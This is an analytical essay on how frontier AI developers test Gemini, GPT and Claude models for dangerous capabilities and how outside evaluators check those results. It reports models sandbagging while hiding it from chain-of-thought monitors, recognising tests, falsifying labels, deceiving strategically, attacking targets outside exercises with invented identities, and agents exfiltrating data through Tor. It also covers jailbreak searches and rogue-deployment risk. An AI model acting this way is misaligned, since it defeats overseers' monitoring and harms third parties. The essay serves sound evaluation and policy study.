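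The other example concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had compared only with earlier Gemini models on six tests. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken the virology test in a harder format, so that comparison favors the model. Even so, adding the expert scores changed the apparent result from a modest gain over the previous Gemini to expert-level performance.

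A reader using STREAM would find almost nothing to grade in the CBRN row for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google gave no benchmark scores there. The November report wouldn't help, since McCaslin and colleagues count only what a developer includes in the document being graded. This rule is strict, but it spares readers from guessing which of last year's methods still apply.

Readers also need to know who did the testing. *Audit Cards* (2025) finds that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. In November, Google summarised outside tests in every domain but referred to the testers only as "third party evaluator(s)".

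### Whether the results support the conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that monitors AI companies' safety practices, raised a more basic objection in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), arguing that developers publish strong capability results and then declare the model safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that the model was only on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous capabilities.

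He treated Google more mildly on cyber, where its scores at the time were low enough to suggest that its conclusion was right, though it had not said what its thresholds were or what would change its conclusion. In biology, he couldn't tell whether Google thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

Stein-Perlman also criticised the companies' elicitation. Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, based on a single attempt per task. It later recalculated the score using several attempts per task and got about 0.72. He said his examples were cherry-picked because too little information was public for a systematic analysis.

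Some readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that current tests don't require the long-term memory or continuous learning that real work does, so a model can score very well and be much less useful in practice. The commenter therefore found Anthropic's thresholds reasonably defensible and thought under-elicitation mattered less, but agreed that the company should explain its reasoning. Another asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation.

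The first reply fairly defends the verdicts, and it has some support from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, in which novices with language models did no better on the main measure. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint about the reports. A company that believes a high score shows little about real danger should say so when it publishes the score, and then explain why a low score is reassuring.

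Google's November report answered part of the criticism by giving details of attempts, scaffolds and tools that earlier cards had lacked. The February card gives less of this detail. Stein-Perlman's main request was that Google explain what result would change its mind. Google still has not done so for RE-Bench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the human solution on average but stayed below the threshold.

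### An outside review of a Google safety case

Readers with more time can examine the whole argument behind a verdict. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Its premise is that a model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most capable humans to cause such harm covertly. Tests showed that the model did not have both.

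*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that safety case using a method from older safety-critical industries. Six people each worked on the review about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they began and could comment on a draft at the end.

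The reviewers praised the safety case as unusually explicit about its structure and weak points. But they found no definition of "severe harm" and no explanation of what "internal deployment" covered, which could mean a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 people. They also couldn't tell whether Google had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or meant it as exploratory research.

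Barrett and colleagues then looked for cases in which someone caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The researchers conclude that access to a critical system and a failure of ordinary controls can be enough to cause severe harm.

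The CrowdStrike case is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. Both cases show that a harmful change can pass normal checks, and a model that needs to get only one such change accepted may not need to be very good at concealment. But both were accidents, so they don't show that a model could sabotage a system on purpose without being noticed beforehand.

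The reviewers also judged that the test results moderately support the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show stealth or situational awareness on Google's tasks. They judged that the results only weakly support the more important claim that the model lacks these abilities in actual use. The situational awareness tests cover a narrow range, the stealth tests are less independent of each other than their number suggests, and Google had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging.

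This review matters for Gemini 3.1 Pro because Google used the same set of challenges for its misalignment row. The newer model was clearly stronger on situational awareness, so Google's argument now depends more on a few overlapping stealth tests. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, has similarly criticised tests for covert capabilities as weak because models probably recognise them and may be under-elicited.

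Barrett and colleagues applied the standard they would expect for a deployment decision, which is demanding for a research paper. They describe the gaps as typical of the field. The review took three months, about the time between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so outsiders are more likely to catch a bad argument in time for the next model than for the current one.

### A protocol for rerunning the Deep Think comparison

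Google published results both with and without Deep Think only for cyber, where its hardest tests are private. An outsider could make the same comparison on RE-Bench, or on the stealth and situational awareness challenges, which Google has released.

Comparing scores with and without Deep Think should show the mode's effect more clearly for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for earlier models. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had its own training, but *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* describes the February 2026 Deep Think upgrade, which Google released without safety results, as a runtime configuration of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If that is correct, both settings use the same weights, and a difference in scores comes from the mode.

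Published figures show that the Deep Think mode can help. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% at its high thinking level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports 84.6% with the mode, which removes about a third of the remaining errors. *Gemini Takes the Lead* puts the cost of the ordinary run at $0.96 per task, while ARC Prize lists about $13.62 per task for Deep Think, about 14 times as much. Puzzles are also a poor guide to performance on long tasks with tools.

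A rerun on RE-Bench could work as follows:

1. Before the first run, publish the tasks, the scoring rules and the planned analysis. To compare results with Google's, use the five tasks that don't need internet access.
2. Record the exact model version and thinking level. According to VentureBeat's *Google Gemini 3.1 Pro first impressions*, the ordinary model has three adjustable levels, so "without Deep Think" could mean any of them. The fairest opponent for Deep Think is the highest.
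3. Use the same scaffold, tools and time limit in both settings, then repeat part of the test with a longer limit. Deep Think may otherwise lose only because it is slow.
4. Run each task 24 times per setting, as Google did in November, and alternate between the settings. If Google changes the model halfway through, the change will then affect both.
5. Record tokens, money and time for every run, and publish the transcripts, including those of failed runs.

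This comes to 240 runs of up to two hours each, or at most 480 hours of agent time, much of which can run in parallel.

The main result should be a graph of score against cost. On RE-Bench, a model can usually see its own score, so a user with several runs would keep the best one. Suppose the scores of *n* runs, from lowest to highest, are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The average best score over all possible choices of *k* runs is

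$$B(k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, x_i,$$

where the fraction is the share of choices in which run *i* comes out best. If four runs score 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3, one run gives 0.75 on average, the better of two gives 1.05 and the best of four gives 1.3. At $5 a run (an illustrative price), the ordinary model's curve passes through 0.75 at $5, 1.05 at $10 and 1.3 at $20. If a Deep Think run costs $20, it has to average more than 1.3 to be the better buy at that budget.

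One task, the Scaling Law Experiment, needs different treatment because the agent can't see its score and so can't choose its best attempt. Google averages the runs on this task, and a rerun should do the same.

If Deep Think's curve starts lower but ends higher, the mode adds ability but needs a larger budget to do so. If the curve stays lower at every budget, the RE-Bench results match the pattern Google reported in cyber. With 24 runs per setting, only large differences will be clear. Suppose success means beating the human solution, and the ordinary model succeeds in 12 of 24 runs while Deep Think succeeds in 15. The difference is 12.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 28 points.

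### What gets in the way

Access is the first obstacle. Google's launch announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, offered developers the ordinary model in preview through an API, which lets other software call the model. Only selected users had API access to Deep Think. Other subscribers had to use the app, where nobody could run RE-Bench by hand because it needs a scaffold that calls the model hundreds of times.

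Long reasoning can also make API requests fail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the company tested rival models through their public APIs for a benchmark comparison. The company left out Claude Opus 4.6 on two science olympiads because the model returned empty responses, and GPT-5.2 on a programming test because of persistent timeouts. A university group using the same APIs would probably have similar trouble.

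Timeouts can bias the result. A mode that thinks for longer will probably time out more often, perhaps on the hardest tasks. Counting timeouts as failures understates the mode's ability, while excluding them removes tasks it struggled with. Testers should report the score both ways.

Rate limits, which cap how much one customer can use a model in a given period, can stretch a test over weeks and give the provider more time to change the model. The cost also grows with the number of runs. If an ordinary run costs $20 and a Deep Think run $200 (again illustrative), the 240 runs cost $26,400, and the testers must also pay for the graphics processors the model uses for its experiments.

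A provider can update a model without changing the name that customers use. The testers can check for this by running the same few tasks at the beginning, middle and end of the test and seeing whether the scores shift. They can't undo an update that Google made between its own test in February and the start of theirs. Once Google withdraws the model, they can no longer run the test.

Refusals and filters hardly affect RE-Bench results, because training models and speeding up code are ordinary work, but they matter a great deal in the other domains. Google trains its models to refuse concrete help with attacks and also filters some requests, so an outsider who runs a hacking test measures the model and its safeguards together. In biology, the public model is most likely to refuse the questions closest to the threat. Only testers with special access can switch the safeguards off.

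Outsiders also can't repeat Google's 13 simulated attacks because the test set is private, though Google has said it hopes to publish more about them. Outsiders can use public hacking challenges instead, but a high score on those wouldn't by itself contradict Google's score.

### What a rerun can settle

Both Google's score and the outsider's are lower bounds on what the model can do. If *M* is the model's best possible score on a task set, *s*₁ is Google's result and *s*₂ the outsider's, then, apart from chance,

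$$M \ge \max(s_1, s_2).$$

A rerun can raise the estimate of a model's capability but never lower it. If an outsider scores below 1.27 on RE-Bench, the most likely explanation is a worse scaffold or a smaller budget. A matching score is mildly reassuring, but both teams may have missed the same way to improve the score.

A higher score is much more informative. Stein-Perlman cites a case from 2025 in which Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic noted that the two scores were not directly comparable. Even so, the gap was ten times the 0.03-point improvement Anthropic measured between Sonnet 3.6 and its next model, Sonnet 3.7.

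Before drawing such a conclusion, the outsider has to rule out chance, cheating and a change of model. Google published no confidence interval for the 1.27, so a rerun that scored 1.35 would be weak evidence. A score of 1.8 from the same version, with transcripts that show no cheating, would mean that Google had underestimated the model.

If the higher score came from Deep Think, Google would not have got the best performance from that mode, and if it came from the ordinary model, Google would also have chosen the weaker setting for its main test.

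Even then, the outsider couldn't say that Gemini 3.1 Pro had crossed the alert threshold, because only Google knows where that threshold lies on the RE-Bench scale.

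## Outside testing with privileged access

A developer can remove most of the obstacles to an outside rerun by switching off the filters, supplying the version it tested, showing the model's raw reasoning, and disclosing the alert threshold in confidence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave some outsiders this kind of access in 2025 and 2026. The outsiders mostly agreed with the developers' verdicts, but some had only a few days to test, and in one case they agreed with a conclusion but found that the developer's evidence didn't support it.

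### What each kind of access lets a tester check

| Access | What it adds | What the tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | The public model with its safeguards | Whether a published score is too low, on tasks the safeguards don't block |
| Safeguards off | Real attempts at dangerous tasks | The model's capability before mitigations, which is what a CCL concerns |
| Visible chain of thought | The model's raw reasoning | Signs that it recognised the test, cheated or held back |
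| Fine-tuning | Further training of the model | Hidden abilities, and what somebody who stole the weights could add |
| Internal documents and staff | Private tests, threshold values, records of how staff use the model | Whether the tests fit the threat and the verdict follows from the results |

"Safeguards off" can mean that the developer has disabled the classifiers or that it has removed the refusals the model learned in training. Classifiers are separate programs that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content, and a developer can disable them for a single tester. To remove the trained refusals, the developer has to supply a different version of the model, usually called helpful-only.

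Access to a helpful-only version can change a test's verdict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, on which OpenAI treats the expert baseline of 80% as a warning mark. Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal counts as correct. A tester with only the ordinary version can't tell where between those two figures Astra's real ability lies, but could find out by asking a helpful-only version the same questions.

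Raw reasoning helps testers catch cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But raw reasoning is becoming less useful for catching deliberate underperformance. OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's own tests are consistent with this result. Astra obeyed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol.

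Fine-tuning restored full performance in every sandbagging model in AISI's auditing game, so access to it matters more than it used to. But OpenAI's summaries of the testing of Astra by AISI, Apollo Research and two specialist groups don't mention fine-tuning.

To check the parts of a threshold claim that aren't test results, outside testers need internal documents and access to staff. They can't learn by running the model whether the developer set the threshold in a sensible place, or whether its employees already do their research much faster with the model's help.

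A poor test is uninformative no matter how much access the testers have. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the settings tested.

### The unnamed testers in Google's reports

Google DeepMind had outside groups test Gemini 3 Pro in every risk domain before its release in November 2025. Google chose the groups for their expertise, and they used their own methods.

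| Domain | What the outsiders tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Help with attack scenarios | Time savings for technically trained users; minimal and sometimes negative value for others |
| Radiological and nuclear | A series of risk evaluations | "Moderate" potential for misuse, the second of four grades |
| Cyber | Tasks modelled on real operations | Faster than people at some well-defined tasks; hard tasks still difficult |
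| Harmful manipulation | About 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism | Few overtly harmful responses |
| Machine-learning research | Ability to sabotage AI research | Better than earlier Gemini models, but inconsistent on complex sabotage |
| Misalignment | Willingness to deceive or to sabotage research | A substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances |

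Google judged most of these findings consistent with its own. This agreement supports Google's conclusions less than it appears to, because the outside testers mostly measured different things. Counting harmful replies to 75,000 prompts doesn't measure how well a model can change people's minds, and testing whether it could sabotage AI research doesn't show whether it could automate or accelerate that research. Google describes no outside attempt at RE-Bench or at its 13 simulated attacks, though its verdicts in those two domains depended mainly on those results.

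The biology result is more useful. The external testers ran a red-teaming exercise much like Google's and separated trained users from untrained ones. The CCL includes medium-resourced actors, so a model that saves trained people time may still matter, and the result puts the model closer to the CCL than "minimal uplift" suggests.

The outside testers' most awkward finding was the deception. Google's experts accepted the finding and said the deception could affect users in rare situations, but they thought severe harm was very unlikely because the model was poor at stealth and situational awareness. They based that judgment on Google's own challenges for those two abilities. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly better on the situational awareness challenges.

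The testers also worked with an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google says the final version was similar and showed no material change in capability. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from Google's own tests, so the outside results are independent evidence only about the earlier version.

Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on independent testing in CBRN, cyber and manipulation, and another on its work with other third parties.

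Google also took part in an exercise closer to the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

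This is better evidence on misalignment than anything in Google's February card, because METR had more access and wrote its own conclusions. But METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so the public can't use this evidence to judge Google. METR also didn't set out to test Google's capability levels.

### Cyber tests with the safeguards off

When AISI tests hacking ability, it tries to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. As a trusted partner, it can test with the developer's cyber classifiers switched off, and it has given agents access to the open internet. Its results are therefore direct evidence of a model's capability before mitigations.

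Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in three of ten runs in April 2026, and a newer version did so in six of ten. That difference alone could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least three runs in ten about a quarter of the time. The newer version was probably better, though, given its result on a second test. Tech Jack Solutions reports that it also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in about three of ten attempts, and that no model had done so before, but Tech Jack Solutions could not check the figures against AISI's original page.

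If a model can improve this much between versions, it matters which version outside testers get. A group that had tested only the April version would have underestimated the capabilities of the version Anthropic had a little later, and could not have known this from its own results.

AISI's tests also allow comparisons between different developers' models on the same tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in two of ten attempts. On expert-level tasks from a separate suite, it averaged 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Google's cyber results can't be compared with these because Google used its own challenges.

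AISI built a new test for GPT-6 Astra after models had attacked real open-source projects. It placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises that were difficult and where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, to see whether Astra would attack targets outside the exercise. Other language models simulated every tool, so no real systems were at risk. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. For example, it wrote malicious contributions to other people's software and invented identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

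AISI published results on 28 September 2026. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports a higher rate for Astra than the system card does, 29.2% of runs with the cyber classifiers off, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card came out more than three weeks before AISI's results, so its rate for Astra and AISI's may come from different versions of the test.

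AISI found that Astra behaved worse than Sol in a harder and more tempting situation, which OpenAI's main comparison had missed. OpenAI had called Astra better aligned than Sol, and in a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. Both results can be true, since a model may behave well in ordinary work and badly when it is stuck on a hacking task. AISI also warned that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and that AISI didn't yet know how much this affected the attacks.

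OpenAI found more hacking ability in Astra than Irregular, an outside security company, did. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber is about hardened targets, so someone with only Irregular's results could have argued that Astra was below it.

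OpenAI's own experts reached the opposite conclusion. They gave Astra web access, the highest reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents, and intervened only for safety supervision. After 29 hours it had broken into a browser build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Within another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also broke a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

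OpenAI gives no budget for Irregular's runs, and the targets may have been different, so the size of the elicitation gap is unknown. Irregular reported working without public internet access. Seven failures are also weak evidence, since a model able to solve a third of such challenges would fail all seven about 6% of the time. An outside tester's score is only a lower bound on the model's capability, and the developer will often have more computing power to raise it with.

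### Results with too little time

Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for three days and could see its chain of thought on two of them. In one test, Astra had to label data for research on the welfare of AI models. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In about half of all samples at the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that, given this level of test awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

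AISI also ran short of time. It measured several abilities that could help Astra avoid monitoring but couldn't finish the tests in which Astra works as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra actually evades monitors.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested under better conditions, which included a helpful-only version of the model and disabled classifiers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the ordinary version scored 57.8% when SecureBio left out refused questions. OpenAI reported 55.8% without adjusting for refusals and 63.1% with refusals counted as correct. This is a rare case in which an outside group and a developer ran the same test on versions of the same model, and their results agree closely. SecureBio also found gains over Sol on some tasks that OpenAI's published tests didn't cover, such as rebuilding biological AI tools from the papers that describe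 them.

Limited access can also hinder the search for ways around the safeguards. Four private companies tried to find jailbreaks for Astra through a special API that showed which layer of protection had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's internal team, which could also see the model's reasoning and the secret safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI doesn't say whether those would have met the same criteria.

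### METR's reviews of Anthropic's conclusions

METR has examined developers' arguments as well as their models. To examine Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the 3 March version.

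METR (2026) is the review most relevant to a "below the threshold" claim. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating AI research and development. METR found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research well before it could automate that research.

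METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the release. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Its review of the paperwork also found errors that no test would have revealed.

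Google's October verdict on Argon and AI research also depends partly on evidence from how its staff work with the model. A review like METR's would be a good way to check it.

Outside testing with privileged access depends on what the developer shares. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists non-public evidence behind Anthropic's case, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw some of this evidence through other collaborations, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

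### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

In all of these tests, the developer decided whom to let in. It could avoid groups it expected to be difficult, and a group that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR is unusually open about this. In its exercise with the four companies, it let any company withdraw without public disclosure until that company had approved the release of its information, and it pushed back only on redactions it considered important. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report. But if a company had withdrawn, readers would not know that it had taken part or what it would have had to hide.

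Payment arrangements vary more. AISI is a government body. METR accepts no compensation for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. By contrast, Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

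Testers that refuse developers' money need another source of funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Free tokens also make testers dependent on developers, since long cyber runs are expensive and a tester can't elicit much without the tokens.

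The right to publish probably matters more than payment. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three levels at Anthropic:

- Evaluators with narrow access, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- Those in the middle get more information and can publish without approval.
- METR, so far alone at the top, has six researchers with company laptops, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

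Anthropic can't block METR's reports. It can ask for redactions in a few defined categories, and METR may then say publicly whether it thought them justified.

Google gave readers much less information about the outside testing of Gemini 3 Pro. It provided only its own summary of the findings and did not name the testers, so readers can't ask them whether the summary is fair.

Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, their colleagues may become more careful about what they tell evaluators.

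### Why developers restrict access

Developers have serious reasons for caution. OpenAI keeps part of its report on Astra's safeguards private because that part could help attackers. It also doesn't publish its detailed biological attack scenarios, though it shared them with selected third parties. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic withholds user data, legal matters and the architecture of its models even from METR.

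Testing without safeguards can also cause the harm it is meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI had agents attack a simulated network with the classifiers off and live internet access. Some of them acted against real people and organisations instead. AISI's security monitoring detected this on 28 July, when data left a test system through the anonymity network Tor. OpenAI counts 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. If a government institute can lose control of a test like this, a developer has reason to ask any tester about its security before removing the safeguards.

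These are good reasons to choose testers carefully and have them work in a secure environment, perhaps the developer's own. They don't explain why a trusted tester should get only three days, an earlier version of the model, or no say in how its findings are presented. Those limits have more to do with release schedules and control over publicity.

### Duties and pledges in late 2026

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the strongest provisions on outside testing. It commits signatories to doing state-of-the-art elicitation themselves and to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, the EU's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it looked for a suitable evaluator early enough and found none.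 Once a model is on the market, the developer should also give some outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either when the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer complies or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. This is the only power described here that doesn't depend on the developer's choice of tester.

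The United States relies mostly on agreements. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that in 2024 the two companies agreed to give the government institute access to major new models before and after release. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR describes the outsider's task as assessing safety practices, so a company could comply by having an auditor check whether it followed its own procedures, without anyone running the model.

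In 2025, California legislators introduced AB 1405, which would have AI auditors register with the state, and SB 813, which would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Registration may make auditors more independent, but it doesn't determine how hard they have to try to elicit a capability.

The pledges on embedded evaluators go further than the accord. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his pledge in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall well short of employee-level access. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four groups will check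 whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

Two of the agreements involve real testing. METR can run its own elicitation experiments on versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, which is much better than three days. Apollo can publish its conclusions even if they are unfavourable, though OpenAI may remove confidential evidence. It can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. However, both groups will be looking for misaligned behaviour, and neither project, as OpenAI describes them, tests whether the model could help somebody build a weapon or attack a network.

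Under its arrangement with Anthropic, METR may repeat a dangerous-capability test but doesn't have to. Of these arrangements, only the EU Code commits developers to having outsiders test for dangerous capabilities, and it lets the outsiders choose their own tests. Google could therefore comply with the Code and the accord even if nobody outside the company ever reran its 13 simulated attacks, with or without Deep Think.
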